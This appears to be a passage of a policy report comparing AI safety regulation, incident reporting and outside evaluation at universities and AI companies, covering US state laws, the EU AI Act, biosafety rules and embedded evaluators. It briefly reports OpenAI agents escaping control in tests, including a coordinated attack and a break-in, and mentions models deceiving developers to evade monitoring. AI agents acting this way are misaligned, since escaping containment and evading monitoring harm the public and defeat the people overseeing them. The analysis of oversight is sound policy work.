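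The nearest university precedent is a computer worm from 1988, which did not involve AI. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the self-copying program from a computer at MIT that November. It spread much faster than he apparently intended and disrupted about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. A court sentenced him to probation and a fine. In one respect this was closer to a laboratory escape than the OpenAI incident, because the program spread by itself and Morris could not stop it.

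Universities might have no AI incidents on record even if they are no more careful than companies. Their models may be less capable or have more safeguards. An academic with eight chips also cannot run tens of thousands of agents at once, and the July attack resulted from large numbers of agents working together.

Universities also run fewer tests. Suppose they ran a thousandth as many as OpenAI and lost control equally often per test. Given OpenAI's 80 incidents, the expected number at universities would be 0.08, and the chance of their having none would be about 92%. The thousandth is a guess, but if the gap is anywhere near that size, a clean record is almost no evidence of who is more careful.

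Universities may also fail to notice or report incidents. OpenAI, which has a security team and large amounts of stored data, still took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. A doctoral student whose agent reached the internet and looked up an answer might discard the result, fix the settings and never mention it. METR has urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents, but nobody can compare the sectors without similar records from universities.

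The first of these reasons is likely to weaken. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Moonshot's open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is already good at hacking. A university group could rent enough computers to run such a model. It would have no safeguards except those the group added, and probably nobody would be on call if an alarm went off at the weekend.

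## Do AI rules and outside checks treat universities and companies alike?

American AI laws mostly bind large companies. The main ones, in California, New York and Illinois, apply to developers that use enormous amounts of computing power, and most strictly to those with large revenues. The federal rules on dangerous pathogen research mostly bind universities, because they come with federal funding that universities can hardly refuse.

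### Three state laws

New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), and California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. In both states, a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 largely follows the other two laws but adds an outside audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The reporting deadlines also differ (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

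| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Large developers |

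In Illinois, even smaller frontier developers must report critical incidents and publish a short account of each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on it. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The computing threshold leaves out nearly every university. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so the 600 that the University of Texas announced in 2024 would need about 13 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its chips for research, and that half could reach the threshold in less than four days.

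New York also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models, IRMI notes. A university that sold an AI service would presumably lose the exemption for that service. Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York universities, has a separate exemption. California has no such exemption for universities. A rich private university there could count as a large developer if it trained a big enough model. Stanford, for example, takes in billions of dollars a year, though no court has considered whether tuition fees and grants count as revenue.

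The Illinois audit will check whether a large developer complies with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. It starts in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must be independent and must get all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). But the company writes its own framework, so an auditor could confirm that the company followed a weak one.

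These laws also carry milder penalties than the biology rules. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. OpenAI should spend $1 million on computing about every ten minutes in 2026. A university that breaks the federal biology policy can lose five years of life-science funding.

The laws also require fewer reports than biology rules do. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed, although a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count. Under the NIH's rules, biology laboratories at containment levels 3 and 4 must report even a potential exposure. If AI developers had a similar duty, regulators would hear about near misses as well as injuries.

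The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order in which President Trump suggested several ways to attack such laws.

### Europe leaves out research in both sectors

The European Union's AI Act has two exclusions for research, and companies can use both. The first covers models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research and development. It mostly helps academics, because companies usually hope to sell something eventually. The second covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is more useful to companies, which do a lot of work on a model before they sell it.

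The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply at a lower threshold of training computation than the American ones. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test the model for dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The 600 Texas chips could reach that threshold in about 16 months, so a determined European university could exceed it. The duties would still not apply if the university used the model only for research.

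A developer that never releases its model may therefore have few obligations under the European law, however capable the model is. The American laws are stricter. Illinois requires large developers to cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and California has a similar rule. The difference matters more now that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep the strongest models inside their companies.

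### Designing a virus on a computer

Under the federal biology policy of July 2026, a scientist with a government grant may use AI to design a more transmissible virus but may not use the grant to make it. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to create the designed agent.

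Under the U.S. government's policy on high-risk life sciences research, the White House science office will convene officials from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy gives this group no deadline and no power to stop a project. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the policy alludes to the risks of AI but doesn't ban its use in hazardous biological projects.

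There are good reasons to restrict laboratory work but not computational work. Most designs would not work, a file cannot infect anyone, the same software helps researchers design vaccines, and a ban on computational work would be hard to enforce. But a file is much easier to copy than a virus, and the person who eventually makes the virus may have no federal grant to lose. The policy also does not stop a professor or a company from publishing biological AI models like the open ones that RAND rated as most worrying.

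Companies that make DNA to order are the obvious place to catch a dangerous design, because most people who want to build one must buy the DNA. In June 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and other technology leaders and scientists signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for these orders. Such a law would apply equally to universities, companies and private buyers.

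### Ethics boards look for human subjects

A university ethics board exists to protect the people researchers study. Under US federal rules, a person becomes a human subject when a researcher interacts with them or uses their identifiable private information. If a doctoral student tests whether an AI agent can break into a simulated company network, there is no human subject, so the board normally has nothing to review. The University of Zurich's committee reviewed the Reddit experiment only because it involved people.

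Even when a board reviews an AI project, under the federal rules it should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge. A board could therefore require consent from volunteers in a persuasion experiment without considering whether the study would help someone build a propaganda tool. Biosafety committees similarly overlook the danger of publishing research that is safe to do.

Stanford has tried to fill the gap. Since 2020, its AI institute has required researchers who want grants to describe how their project could harm society and what they would do about it. Professors from several fields review each project before the institute releases any money. After the first year, 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the review had influenced their project's design. That is encouraging, though the survey was small and the researchers were judging their own projects.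 The review also applies only to the institute's grants, so a Stanford professor with money from elsewhere can avoid it.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

AI companies don't need an ethics board's approval for most model experiments, but the largest have begun to let outsiders observe their work. Previously, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use, which nobody can judge by questioning the model.

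In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the non-profit METR what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. The evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

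Altman promised in September that outsiders would get "employee-like access", and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to what Altman promised. Transluce and Apollo Research both study how AI models behave, and their terms differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic.

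| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow, preset categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
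| Other terms | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can say whether a redaction was justified | Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for waiting periods before assessors publish.

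Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

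The assessors have some protection against being used for publicity. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who work there. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it could not examine. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full findings.

METR's first major report on Anthropic after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how large such gaps can be. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this report,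 Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader power than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered preset categories.

A committee of the British parliament then asked for the full version. Anthropic refused in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter signed by its head for the UK and Ireland (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The request is reasonable because Anthropic's stated worry is that publication would help its competitors.

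METR's terms have nevertheless improved. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. The reviewers also had to rely on Anthropic's internal report alone.

University laboratories have no comparable evaluators. Their usual outside check is peer review, which comes after the experiment and covers only what the researchers chose to write down. The embedded evaluators can see failed tests and unreleased models that a journal referee would not. But a professor can publish criticism of a colleague's work without anyone's permission, whereas the evaluators depend on the company for access.

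### A biosafety committee for AI?

An AI version of the institutional biosafety committee would review risky experiments at both universities and companies before they start. Audits and embedded evaluators don't do this reliably, because the Illinois auditor will come once a year, and an evaluator can advise against a test but apparently cannot stop it.

The biosafety committee's narrow focus on containment would be less of a weakness in AI. Before OpenAI's July tests, a committee could have asked ordinary containment questions, such as whether the agents could reach each other, whether monitoring was on and who would respond to an alarm. Good answers might have prevented the break-in. A committee would be less helpful in deciding whether to publish a model's weights, unless its rules explicitly gave it that job.

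Deciding which experiments need review would be harder in AI than in biology. Genetic engineering is a recognisable technique, so biologists usually know when their work needs review. AI researchers modify and test models every day, and a committee that had to approve each change would soon stop reading the applications. A workable rule might cover only tests in which researchers remove safeguards from a highly capable model, give many agents powerful tools, or connect them to outside systems. The committee could approve a series of similar tests together and require a new review when a more capable model arrives.

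Biosafety committees also miss projects that scientists don't report. An AI committee could do better if the computing centre refused to run certain jobs without an approval number. A researcher could still hide a project by renting computers elsewhere, but that would take more deliberate effort than simply not reporting it.

Independent review would be as difficult to achieve in AI as it is in biology. A university committee would consist largely of the researchers' colleagues, a company's would consist of employees with shares, and hired reviewers would need repeat business. The draft federal Great American AI Act offers one remedy. Under the bill, the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, DLA Piper reports. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Reviewers who were too lenient would risk losing their licences, whereas the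 NIH's registration of biosafety committees does not deter leniency very well.

Whether universities and AI companies are treated alike depends mostly on the rule's legal basis. If Congress made such a committee a condition of federal research grants, universities would have to set one up, but most AI companies would not. If Congress instead required a committee for anyone who runs a certain kind of experiment, much as select-agent law imposes duties on anyone who holds a listed pathogen, both would have to set one up.

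### Should universities be exempt?

The argument for exempting universities is that they rarely train models near the frontier, and that a small research group cannot pay for the lawyers and security staff that a company with $500 million in revenue can. If professors had to write a safety framework before testing a model, fewer of them would run tests, and the public would depend more on what companies report about themselves.

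The weakness of this argument is that a dangerous ability can cost far less to copy than to create. A laboratory that could never train a frontier model can download one, modify it and share the result. It can also copy a stronger model's abilities by distillation. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. This gap helps universities and small companies equally, so repealing the academic exemption would not close it.

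The computing threshold also creates uncertainty because it counts the original training run as well as later modifications. A group that slightly changes a downloaded frontier model could arguably become a frontier developer itself. Lawmakers probably did not mean to put a doctoral student in the same category as OpenAI. A better rule would exempt small, low-risk projects in academia and industry, and require anyone who removes safeguards from a very capable model to secure it and report if it escapes.

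New York's exemption makes little difference while universities have so few chips. It would matter if governments built the large public AI laboratories that some researchers want. If Empire AI grew into one and trained a frontier model, the RAISE Act would not require it to publish a safety framework or report a critical incident, though a company with the same model and enough revenue would have to do both.
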